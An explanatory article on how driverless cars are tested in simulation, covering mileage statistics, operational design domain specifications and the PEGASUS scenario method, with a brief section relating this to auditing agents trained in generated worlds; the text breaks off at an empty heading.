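# Scenario coverage and operational design domains in driverless-car simulation testing, and their use for auditing generated training worlds

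## Why driverless cars are tested by scenario

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving while the system is switched on. SAE International, an engineering body, defines three grades of ADS on its scale of driving automation. A car with conditional automation drives itself in certain conditions but may ask a person to take over. A car with high automation also drives itself only in certain conditions, but never needs a person to take over. A car with full automation can drive wherever and whenever a human could. Lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control sit lower on the scale because a human still does part of the driving. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as roads, weather, traffic and speed.

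Before an ADS carries the public, its developer has to give some evidence that it is safe. Much of that evidence now comes from simulation, in which engineers describe traffic situations, let the driving software steer through them, and count what goes wrong. Developers could instead drive real cars and count the crashes, but the worst crashes are so rare that the cars would have to cover an impractical distance to measure how often they happen.

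### How far a car must drive to prove anything

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how much test driving it would take to show that a driverless car does no worse than human drivers.

They begin with the most favourable case, a car that kills nobody during the whole test. Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is F. The chance of getting through a mile without one is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)^n, if one mile has no bearing on the next. A long clean record counts as evidence because a dangerous car would be unlikely to produce it. So the developer picks a confidence level C and drives until a car with death rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of a record that clean:

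(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and the formula shrinks to

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 2.996 divided by that rate. In Kalra and Paddock's example, a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. For 99% confidence, the distance rises to roughly 420 million miles. For 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for single components, it falls to about 64 million.

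The 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would pass this test one time in twenty. But a car twice as safe as a human would cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would finish without a death only about 22% of the time. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. After a single death, the developer needs about 435 million miles in total, with no second death, to make the same claim.

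Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also work out two harder cases. The table gives their results at 95% confidence for deaths and two more common events.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
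| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To estimate a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester has to observe about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths occur in 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the 100-car fleet 400 years.

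Miles driven are a good basis for measuring crash rates and a tolerable one for injury rates. By 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes. Researchers who compared that record with human driving found signs of fewer property-damage crashes, but the miles were too few to support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

Some objections to these numbers have merit. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), published by SAE, criticizes RAND, along with Mobileye and Volvo in similar estimates, for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the 275 million figure, which was derived without a bell curve, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures. The objection does apply to anyone who uses their bell-curve formulas for a fleet with only two or three deaths.

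A fleet of more than 100 cars would cover the miles faster. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, points out that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size is a product already on the road, so the evidence would arrive after the release decision it should inform. Developers also keep changing the software, and Kalra and Paddock note that verifying a change in performance itself takes many millions of miles.

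The benchmark, the human death rate, varies with time and place. The US rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.20 in 2024, and using the 2024 figure would cut the clean-record distance to about 250 million miles. More importantly, Kalra and Paddock chose 1.09, an average over all roads and weather, for a fully automated car. A robotaxi that keeps to one city's streets should be compared with the human rate on those streets, which may be quite different. None of these adjustments makes the distance short enough for a test fleet to drive before launch.

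### Scenes, scenarios and runs

Testers learn very little from most test miles because nothing significant happens in them. Scenario-based testing skips those miles and covers only situations where something significant might happen.

In scenario-based testing, a scene is a snapshot of the road and its surroundings, including everything that can move, the people or systems taking part, and the relationships among them. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) quotes this definition, along with the remark that a scene can be described completely only in a simulated world. On a real road, the description depends on what an observer or sensor picked up, so parts of it will be missing or wrong.

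A scenario is a sequence of scenes over a period of time. It starts from an initial scene, and actions and events link each scene to the next. The car under test is called the ego vehicle, which *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes as the one "from which the world is perceived".

In a cut-in scenario, the ego vehicle starts out travelling in the right-hand lane of a motorway with a van beside it on the left. The van moves across into the gap ahead, then brakes. The test gives the ego vehicle a task, such as staying in its lane, but leaves it free to react, because the purpose is to see how it reacts. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) gives the example of a car that must turn left but may slow down partway through, departing from its instructions, because it has detected an oncoming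 vehicle.

A simulation run is one execution of a scenario in a simulator, with every detail specified, including the van's speed, the length of the gap and the wetness of the road. Varying these values can produce thousands of different runs from the same cut-in. Definitions differ on whether a scenario includes the values. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses a definition in which a scenario is always quantitative and a description in words covers a class of scenarios. Researchers also disagree about whether the pass mark is part of the scenario or part of the test built around it.

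### What scenario testing saves, and what it leaves open

The saving is easiest to see by splitting the death rate into pieces:

deaths per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + (deaths in situations not on the list)

Here f is how often a given situation occurs per mile driven, and p is the chance that it ends in a death when it occurs. Records of ordinary traffic can provide f for each situation, and simulation can estimate p without waiting for the situation to occur on the road.

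Suppose a dangerous kind of cut-in happens once in a million miles, and the developer wants to show that no more than one in a thousand of them ends in a death with its car driving. The zero-event formula works for runs as well as for miles, so the developer needs three divided by one in a thousand, or 3,000 runs without a death. A computer can get through these quickly, but cars on the road would have to drive 3 billion miles to meet 3,000 such cut-ins.

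Testing by scenario works only if the 3,000 runs have the same mix of speeds, gaps and weather as real cut-ins, since 3,000 gentle ones would prove almost nothing. The simulator must also accurately model the tyres, the sensors and the other driver. The last term of the sum, which covers situations not on the list, gets no runs at all. A car could pass every test its developer wrote even if most of the deaths it caused would happen in those situations, and the test results would not reveal this.

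In scenario testing, the tester has to ask whether the chosen scenarios were the right ones, rather than whether the cars have driven far enough. The tester judges the choice against the ODD, which *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of methods for finding dangerous situations, treats as a space of scenarios within which the ego vehicle is supposed to drive safely. The tester then has to show that a finite set of tests gives enough evidence about that whole space. Much of the method for doing so goes back to PEGASUS, a German research project. Kalra and Paddock listed simulation and scenario testing among the alternatives to judging safety by distance driven, but doubted that even these could establish a car's safety before the public started using it.

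### The same question about generated worlds

Other machines besides cars also practise in simulation, and some simulators are now themselves learned from data. A world model, as the term is used here, is a learned model that generates an environment which responds to an agent's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, turns a text prompt into a place that a user can move through at 24 frames per second for a few minutes. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that the model creates each frame from the description and the user's actions, whereas other methods start from an explicit 3D representation. The user can also type in a change of weather or a new character partway through. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced its successor in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026.

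DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a general agent, meaning an AI system trained to act across many kinds of task and setting. It is a version of the company's Gemini model that watches a screen and works a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing commercial video games, and its main training did not use Genie. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) also reports what the team calls a preliminary trial, in which the agent practised in city scenes made by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A separate Gemini model scored a video of each attempt out of 100, and the agent trained on its own scored attempts. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where the agent had not practised. The trial was small, centred on navigation and judged by an AI model. According to The Free Press Journal's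 *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, DeepMind says Genie 4 worlds could train agents such as SIMA, and Waymo, the robotaxi company, has adopted Genie 3 for driving simulation.

In the SIMA 2 trial, the training loop can run without anyone looking at the worlds. The scoring model rates the agent's attempt, on points such as whether it finished the task and how directly, so a street that behaves unlike any real street could go unnoticed. A person could check a few worlds by hand, but not the "unlimited curriculum" of environments that Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe. A reviewer also could not see any world in full beforehand, because what appears next depends on what the agent does. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* describes the danger as an agent that becomes "very good at solving problems that don't exist outside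 the simulation".

An auditor of an agent trained in generated worlds has much the same problem as an engineer testing a driverless car. Both must use a finite amount of simulated experience to judge how a system will behave across a much larger set of conditions. The auditor needs to know which of the engineers' methods can show that the generated worlds contained the conditions the agent is meant to work in, and that what happened in those worlds is sound enough to count as evidence.

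## Specifying where a vehicle is meant to drive

A car's operational design domain must be written down before anyone can judge whether tests cover it. The developer writes it, test engineers derive scenarios from it, and the car's software compares it with the road while driving.

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE's J3016, which also sets out the levels of automation. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". SAE mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent, but only as examples. ASAM, an association of carmakers and tool vendors that writes standards for test software, adds the rule that each feature has exactly one ODD. A motorway feature that works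 by day and by night therefore has a single ODD that includes both, while a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature has two ODDs.

"City streets in good weather" would satisfy SAE's definition but would be of little use to a tester. Standards bodies have therefore written taxonomies, which are ordered lists of the conditions an ODD should address.

### Sorting the conditions

BSI, the British standards body, published its taxonomy in 2020 as PAS 1883. *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, has the same three top-level branches.

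| Branch | What belongs in it | Example attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things that stay in one place | School zones, road type, slope, lane width, lane markings, signs, roundabouts |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, atmosphere and data connections | Rainfall, snowfall, wind, air temperature, particles in the air, light |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Types of road user, the ego vehicle's own speed |

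A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery, because its state changes but its location does not.

ISO leaves the level of detail to whoever writes the ODD, but an ODD that includes an attribute also includes everything beneath it in the hierarchy. A developer who writes "rainfall" has therefore claimed that the car can handle a cloudburst. If the car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, the ODD has to state that limit. Likewise, an ODD that names a zone includes everything inside that zone except what the writer explicitly excludes.

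The writer of an ODD also has to decide how to treat conditions it doesn't mention. A restrictive ODD includes only the conditions it lists, while a permissive ODD includes everything except the conditions it lists as excluded. If the taxonomy has an entry for smoke but the developer never considered it, smoke falls outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one, which would allow the car to drive in it.

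### The design, the deployment and the road right now

ISO separates the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where the car will be deployed. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. ISO's broader term, operational domain, covers any set of operating conditions, whether real or simulated.

Ali Shakeri of the German Aerospace Center shows how these fit together with a small example. Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach*, takes only two attributes, road type and time of day. An operational domain is then a set of pairs:

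{motorway, regional, rural} × {day, night}

This gives six pairs, and the current domain is always one of them, such as (regional, day). Suppose a system's ODD is {(motorway, day), (motorway, night)} and an operator wants to run it on motorways and regional roads by day. The target domain is then {(motorway, day), (regional, day)}. Subtracting the ODD from the target domain leaves (regional, day), the conditions in which the operator plans to use the system but for which it was not designed.

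Real ODDs are harder to write because attributes depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a car may travel at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. A separate range for each attribute, with rain allowed and speeds up to 70 allowed, would wrongly admit a car doing 70 in the rain. The ODD has to state the combination:

(dry and speed ≤ 70) or (rain and speed ≤ 40)

ISO is inconsistent about how the ODD relates to the target domain. It expects the target domain to be the larger of the two in many cases, but later expects the ODD to contain the target domain. The later passage is best read as what a buyer should demand, and the earlier one as what the buyer will get, since ISO also concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs in the target domain. Every car will therefore sometimes be outside its ODD.

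A European glossary entry, FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), blurs the terms further by listing the current and target operational domains as synonyms of the ODD, which would make it impossible to describe a car leaving its ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy" because the attributes describe operational domains in general. The objection is correct, and a car can check the road against its ODD only because the same attributes describe both.

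### A motorway domain in words and in code

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a conditional automation system. Shakeri (2024), in *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*, lists the conditions for switching on its 60 km/h version: a German motorway in heavy traffic, at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels. A similar system might have this ODD, in which the numbers for traffic and rain are only illustrative:

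*The system drives by day or night on motorways with at least two lanes each way and clear lane markings, at up to 60 km/h, when there are at least 25 vehicles in each kilometre of lane. It does not drive in tunnels, in snowfall, or in rain heavier than 2.5 mm an hour.*

"Heavy traffic" has become a count of vehicles because ISO asks for an objective measure of every attribute. A program needs one too.

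Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, write ODDs in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. The developer first writes a template, which fixes what an ODD must contain and which values are legal, and then fills it in. Here is the motorway ODD done their way, much shortened:

```
// motorway_template.pkl
class MotorwayODD {
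  road_type: "motorway"|"primary_road"|"local_road"
  min_lanes_each_way: Int(isBetween(1, 6))
  min_vehicles_per_lane_km: Int(isBetween(0, 150))
  max_speed_kmh: Float(isBetween(0, 130))
  max_rain_mm_per_h: Float(isBetween(0, 100)) = 0.0
  clear_lane_marking: Boolean = false
  blurred_lane_marking: Boolean = false
  day: Boolean = false
  night: Boolean = false
  tunnel: Boolean = false
  snowfall: Boolean = false
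}
```

```
// jam_system.pkl
import "motorway_template.pkl"

jam_system: motorway_template.MotorwayODD = new {
  road_type = "motorway"
  min_lanes_each_way = 2
  min_vehicles_per_lane_km = 25
  max_speed_kmh = 60.0
  max_rain_mm_per_h = 2.5
  clear_lane_marking = true
  day = true
  night = true
}
```

Pkl rejects a file that breaks the template. When Skoglund and colleagues capped the speed limit at 30 in their template and entered 31, Pkl stopped and showed the broken rule and its line. It also stops if the developer leaves out a value that has no default, such as the road type above. Once the file passes, Pkl can convert it into a common data format, which another program uses to draw a tree diagram for human reviewers.

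The template above is restrictive because any Boolean condition the developer leaves out stays false. A template that set `tunnel` to true would instead put tunnels into every ODD whose developer left that default unchanged. Skoglund and colleagues see an advantage in letting engineers leave parameters outside their focus at default values, but a reviewer should check the defaults as closely as the values engineers enter.

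There is little evidence so far that Pkl suits the job. Skoglund and colleagues judged their own proof of concept against eight criteria they had written themselves, and found that it met five and partly met three. Pkl has no built-in version management. The code also does not refer directly to the ISO taxonomy, so someone has to make sure that `clear_lane_marking` in the file matches ISO's definition.

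ASAM is trying to supply that shared meaning with OpenODD, a standard it released in April 2025. ASAM (2025) describes a common data model for taxonomies and for rules that include or exclude conditions. Developers can write the model in several formats, including spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and translate between them. OpenODD also covers the current and target domains, so one model can describe both the ODD and the road. Skoglund and colleagues left compatibility with OpenODD to future work.

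Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, use a YAML notation close to OpenODD's, though not yet fully aligned with it. In that style the motorway ODD would look something like this:

```
motorway_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: motorway
    lanes_each_way: > 1
    vehicles_per_lane_km: > 24
    lane_marking: clear
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    speed: > 60 km/h
    rainfall: > 2.5 mm/h
    tunnel: true
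    snowfall: true
```

This version is a logical formula, which places no limit on anything it leaves out. It has no line about day or night, so the system may drive at either time. In the Pkl file, by contrast, deleting `night = true` would confine the system to daylight. An engineer who translated one file into the other line by line could change the ODD without noticing.

New versions of a taxonomy create a similar risk. If a later version adds an entry for smoke, every older permissive ODD then covers smoke. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) recommends tying each ODD to a single version of the language and showing the user any change of meaning when the ODD is migrated to another version.

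### How the car watches its own limits

While driving, the car estimates the value of each attribute from its sensors and other data, and compares the result with its ODD. Rafie and colleagues built VeriODD, a tool that makes this comparison by turning the ODD and the current conditions into logical formulas. A program called a solver then checks whether all the formulas can be true together. If they cannot, the car is outside its ODD.

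One example is a parking system whose ODD requires a parking space longer than 12 metres on a curve, and rules out puddles or snow if the space is on the hard shoulder or partly in the driving lane. The vehicle currently faces a snow-covered 13-metre space on a curve, on the shoulder. The length and the curve are acceptable, but the combination of snow and shoulder is excluded, so the solver reports that the formulas cannot all be true. The tool can also check an ODD without any current conditions, to catch contradictory rules that no road could satisfy.

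Rafie and colleagues ran 145 tests of the translation into formulas and timed the tool on ODDs with up to 1,000 variables. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations checked. These results concern only the logic and do not show that a car can tell snow from a wet surface.

The published method can also wrongly pass a car when a reading is missing. The solver looks for any values that fit, so if the car does not report the surface, the solver can fill in a dry one, and the check passes even if the ground is covered in snow. A safer check would test whether the reported conditions could hold while the ODD was violated, and pass only if they could not. The car would then be inside its ODD whatever the missing reading was.

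ISO says the system needs to forecast that the car will leave its operational design domain early enough to act on it. If the design relies on a person in the driver's seat, the system can then hand over to them through what ISO calls a transition demand. It can also switch to a reduced mode, as in ISO's speed example, where the car slows from 70 to 40 km/h because rain has started. Or it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safer state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

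The amount of warning a car gets depends on the attribute. A car travelling at 60 km/h has two minutes' warning of a tunnel two kilometres ahead on its map, but it may have no warning of a cloudburst. ISO therefore lets an ODD include a time limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, which a developer could use to keep the car within its ODD while it hands over or pulls off the road. ISO asks for tests inside the ODD, across its edge and outside it, where the system should not switch on. However, the standard does not set monitoring requirements, so each developer has to demonstrate the quality of its monitor separately.

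### Can the list ever be finished?

All of this assumes that the taxonomy contains the conditions that matter. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (2019), Koopman and Fratrik doubt that any list can. US government guidance at the time named road types, geography, speed range, weather and "other domain constraints". In Koopman and Fratrik's experience of autonomous vehicle projects, the list of "other" constraints was long, and hard to write for anyone who had not done it before.

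Their own list of ODD factors includes blue stop signs, traffic lights mounted sideways, the social norms drivers use to negotiate a gap, and temporary traffic rules for a hurricane evacuation. They also list objects and events a car may meet, including funeral processions, street dining, low-flying aircraft and a bouncing drink can that a sensor might take for an obstacle. Further lists cover the car's manoeuvres and its faults, such as insects smashed on a sensor. They call these lists "almost certainly incomplete".

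Koopman and Fratrik also argue that for each combination across all four lists, the developer must either make sure that the car handles it or declare it outside the system's intended operation. Dismissing a combination as unlikely is not enough, because a large fleet often meets unlikely events. A fleet that drives 600 million miles a year would meet a once-in-ten-million-miles event about 60 times a year. Two factors that the car handles well on their own may also be dangerous together, so counting combinations of attributes is a separate problem.

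A narrow ODD reduces what a car must recognise. A car that never leaves Phoenix does not need to recognise foreign stop signs, but it may still meet a funeral procession. Even if the ODD excludes funeral processions, the car must recognise one to know that it has left the ODD.

A written list can at least be inspected and extended, as Koopman and Fratrik point out. They offered theirs as the start of a public master list, so that no company has a crash because of a factor that others already knew about. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* also treats it as a starting point. ISO allows developers to add attributes as long as they justify them and put them in the right place in the hierarchy. Extension also works in practice. When Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues found the driving specification inadequate for vehicles in underground mines, they wrote a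 taxonomy for mines.

This reply is partly right, because a reviewer can see that a written list has no entry for smoke and ask for one, which is impossible when the domain exists only in the developer's head. But the gap was easy to notice because a mine is so unlike a road, and an omission on an ordinary street may go unnoticed until a car encounters it. ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive and asks only for relative completeness, meaning that every ODD should classify each attribute in its taxonomy as inside or outside the domain.

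An ODD can state that passenger cars will be present but not how their drivers behave, because ISO deliberately leaves behaviour to the scenarios. The same ODD therefore covers a road full of patient drivers and a road full of reckless ones. Koopman and Fratrik's factors, by contrast, include social norms and how road users signal to each other. The question came up again at the UN in spring 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed correcting draft guidance on this point because an ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. ISO has begun a separate taxonomy for behaviour, a project dated to February 2026 in *Road Vehicles*, a page from the German standards body DIN.

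*ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, found no established method for documenting ODDs for safety work and no guidance on how detailed they should be. Two manufacturers could both declare the same ODD, "motorways in light rain", when only one of them had considered spray from lorries.

The UN working group that drafted the rules on automated driving systems adopted in June 2026, including UN Regulation 185, left open how to describe an operational design domain (ODD). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* summarises the group's May 2026 list of future work, which includes "ODD description taxonomy" among the items the original rules did not address. In a later version of the list, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*, the item is "consistent Operational Design Domain description". Until the group settles this, an authority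 comparing two manufacturers' claims to have tested their whole domain will first have to find out whether the two domains cover the same roads.

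## From a described situation to a runnable test

Before a simulator can run a test, an engineer has to choose a situation inside the car's operational design domain (ODD) and set a value for every detail. Much of the usual method comes from PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019. Its 17 partners included five carmakers, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The federal economics ministry subsidized 16.3 million euros of its budget of about 34.5 million.

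The PEGASUS partners worked on one example, a "highway chauffeur" with conditional automation. It follows traffic at speeds from 0 to 130 km/h, changes lanes and brakes in an emergency. This basic function excludes construction sites, motorway exits and extreme weather.

Road testing alone was not feasible. Steininger (2019), a TÜV SÜD engineer, calculates in a talk on the project, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, that it would take 6.14 billion kilometres of driving to show that the chauffeur halves the risk of a fatal motorway crash. The partners instead collected traffic recordings, accident records and traffic rules, and derived scenarios from them. They then planned to vary the details of each scenario, run the variants in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road, and use the results as evidence in a safety argument. A van cutting in on the motorway shows what each step involves.

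### One cut-in at three levels

Experts who discuss hazards need a scenario described in words, engineers who write requirements need ranges of numbers, and a simulator needs an exact value for every parameter. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) concluded in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* that no single description can serve all three uses, and proposed three levels of description.

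A functional scenario describes the situation in words, using an agreed vocabulary. The cut-in might read: *The ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane of a straight, dry motorway by day. A van in the lane to its left is a short way ahead and travelling no faster. The van moves into the ego vehicle's lane.*

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. "A short way ahead" becomes a gap of 10 to 60 metres between the ego vehicle's front bumper and the van's rear bumper when the van starts to move across. Every term must become a number or a condition on numbers. For example, Menzel and colleagues translate "the car follows the truck" into the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. The engineer can also state how often each value occurs in real traffic and how the parameters depend on each other.

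A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, and it is the only level of scenario that can run. To make it a test case, the engineer adds the behaviour expected of the car and the equipment that will run the test.

The table shows the logical cut-in and three of its concrete versions. The ranges are illustrative.

| | Logical scenario | Number of values | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
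| Ego speed | 60 to 130 km/h, steps of 10 | 8 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Gap | 10 to 60 m, steps of 5 | 11 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Van's speed relative to ego | 0 to −30 km/h, steps of 5 | 7 | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| Time the van takes to change lanes | 2 to 7 s, steps of 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Combining the values in every possible way gives 8 × 11 × 7 × 6 = 3,696 concrete scenarios, which a computer can run easily. But four parameters are very few. PEGASUS's example, in which the ego vehicle approaches a slow traffic jam on a rainy curve, has ten, including lane width, curve radius and raindrop size. Five values for each would give almost 10 million concrete scenarios. Testers therefore try to pick representative values, such as those at the edges of a range. Menzel and colleagues point out that the established techniques for picking them do not determine how much testing is enough.

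### Six layers of a scene

The cut-in description above omits guardrails, roadworks and phone signal. An engineer may leave these out on purpose or forget them, and a checklist helps to tell which. PEGASUS used a layered description of the road scene, which grew from four layers to six as researchers separated traffic signs from the road itself, then added digital information.

The layers' labels and contents changed as the model grew, until *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) set out a single version for motorways and cities.

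| Layer | Examples | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs, traffic lights | Straight motorway with marked lanes |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps | Not specified |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, covered markings | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | Ego vehicle and van |
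| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, wind, light, icy or wet surface | Daylight, dry road |
| 6. Digital information | State of a traffic light, messages between vehicles | Not specified |

All four parameters of the cut-in belong to layer 4. An engineer who wants the same cut-in in the rain changes only layer 5. Layers 1 to 3 stay constant during a scenario, so engineers can reuse one road model in many tests. This split matches two standard file formats, OpenDRIVE for the road and OpenSCENARIO for what happens on it.

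An object can change layers. A roadside tree belongs to layer 2. A falling tree belongs to layer 4 because it is moving, and once it lies across the road it is a temporary change in layer 3. A traffic light belongs to two layers at once, because its post and lamps are in layer 1 and its current colour is in layer 6.

The model includes only what someone could physically observe, so it covers the van's indicator but not the driver's wish to reach the next exit. Scholtes and colleagues made this choice so that the description would not depend on any particular driver or car. A tester who wants the van driver to have intentions has to model them separately.

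The layers sort the items an engineer has already listed. Engineers have also used them to argue that a set of scenarios is complete, which is a much stronger claim.

### Where the scenarios come from

The cut-in is an obvious choice because everyone who drives on motorways has seen one, but a full set of scenarios needs a more systematic source than everyday driving experience.

Experts can write scenarios from their own knowledge. They can also generate them from a fixed vocabulary, replacing "straight" with "curve" or "van" with "motorcycle" until they have used every term. The results can include situations that nobody has recorded, but the vocabulary doesn't show how often each one occurs. Scenarios written from experience also tend to overlap, and a recorded event may fit two of them or none.

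Traffic recordings provide the missing numbers. In the PEGASUS method, engineers convert recorded drives into a common format, find the safety-relevant moments, and match each one to a logical scenario. A thousand recorded cut-ins, for example, would show which gaps are common and which are rare. But the most dangerous combinations are the least likely to be recorded, so a catalogue built only from recordings would need an enormous amount of driving to include them all. PEGASUS therefore used expert knowledge to choose the logical scenarios and recorded data to fill in their parameters.

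Another approach starts from crashes. The catalogue that PEGASUS used to classify motorway scenarios assumes that the ego vehicle drives straight ahead at a constant speed. It groups the possible collisions by which part of the ego vehicle the other object, called the challenger, would strike, and by where the challenger started. Our van is a challenger that starts ahead in another lane and would cause a frontal collision.

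The description includes other vehicles only if they make the challenge harder or easier. A lorry in the next lane might block the ego vehicle's escape or hide the van until late. A slow car in front of the van might cause the van to change lanes, and an ego vehicle that detects the slow car can predict the cut-in and prepare for it. Leaving out all other traffic keeps the number of parameters down. A lorry that only blocks the way also needs far less detail than the van.

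Every scenario in such a catalogue is dangerous by construction, and engineers can link it to accident statistics to see how common and severe that kind of crash is. The catalogue leaves out single-vehicle crashes, such as a skid off the road. Weber, Eckstein and colleagues also derive basic safety-relevant scenarios for motorways from evidence in *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn*, a report for Germany's federal road research institute.

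Speh, Brade and colleagues point out in *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on its part in the project, that accident records show where human drivers fail, while the risks created by automation have to be worked out from knowledge of the system. For example, no collection of human crashes contains a case of a radar mistaking a metal sign for a stopped car.

None of the three sources is enough by itself. Only expert knowledge can cover events nobody has recorded, so the list has to come from experts. The data can then show which parts of the list matter most.

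### What counts as a pass

The 3,696 runs need a pass mark. A common measure is time to collision, the time left before two vehicles touch if both keep their current speeds:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

In run B the gap is 20 metres and the ego vehicle is closing at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. The time to collision is 2.4 seconds when the van starts to move across. Suppose the van straddles the lane line halfway through its lane change. If the ego vehicle has not slowed by then, the time to collision has fallen by half the lane-change time:

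time to collision at the line = gap ÷ closing speed − ½ × lane-change time

For run B that is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 seconds, and for run A it is a comfortable 12.4 seconds. For run C it is 1.2 − 3 = −1.8 seconds, which means the ego vehicle reaches the van's rear bumper well before the van reaches the line. The van then either steers into the ego vehicle's side or ends up behind it.

Run C is therefore not a cut-in unless the ego vehicle slows down. The same is true of 264 of the 3,696 combinations, or 7%. Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include conditions that link its parameters, and here the gap would have to exceed the closing speed multiplied by half the lane-change time. The engineer should move the 264 to a different logical scenario, with ranges chosen for it, rather than just delete them, since a van steering into the car's side is also dangerous.

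Now suppose the car passes if it never collides and its time to collision never falls below 1.5 seconds. In another 360 combinations, including run B, the time to collision at the line is below 1.5 seconds unless the car has already begun to slow. To pass these, the car has to notice the van drifting or indicating and react before the van enters its lane, so the criterion tests anticipation as well as braking.

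It also misses some dangerous runs. In 528 combinations the van travels at the ego vehicle's speed, so the gap stays constant and the time to collision is infinite. In one of these, the ego vehicle travels at 130 km/h with the van 10 metres ahead, a distance it covers in less than 0.3 seconds. If the van braked even lightly, a crash would be almost certain. A pass mark for cut-ins therefore also needs a minimum following distance, and the logical scenario should include the van's braking.

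Steininger explains that evaluators in PEGASUS checked each test case in four stages and combined the results into one verdict. In one of his examples, a test case fails two of the four stages and still passes overall.

A verdict like that can be reasonable, because the car may not be to blame for the danger. Speh and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a fast car comes up behind a slower one that is about to pull out to overtake a lorry. Several seconds earlier, the fast car could prevent the conflict by easing off, or the slower one could do so by waiting or indicating early. It is hard to say who should act, because each driver is guessing what the other will do. Later, the duties are clearer. The fast car has to slow down if the slower one has indicated in good time, and can only brake if the slower one pulls out suddenly without indicating.

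Bosch proposed judging an automated car by whether it caused the danger, made it worse or failed to reduce it, and by whether it had a reasonable alternative. This would be fairer than a fixed threshold, but someone would have to decide how early an indicator counts as "in good time", perhaps from court rulings. The partners concluded that they could not develop such a measure before the project ended.

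### Simulator, proving ground and road

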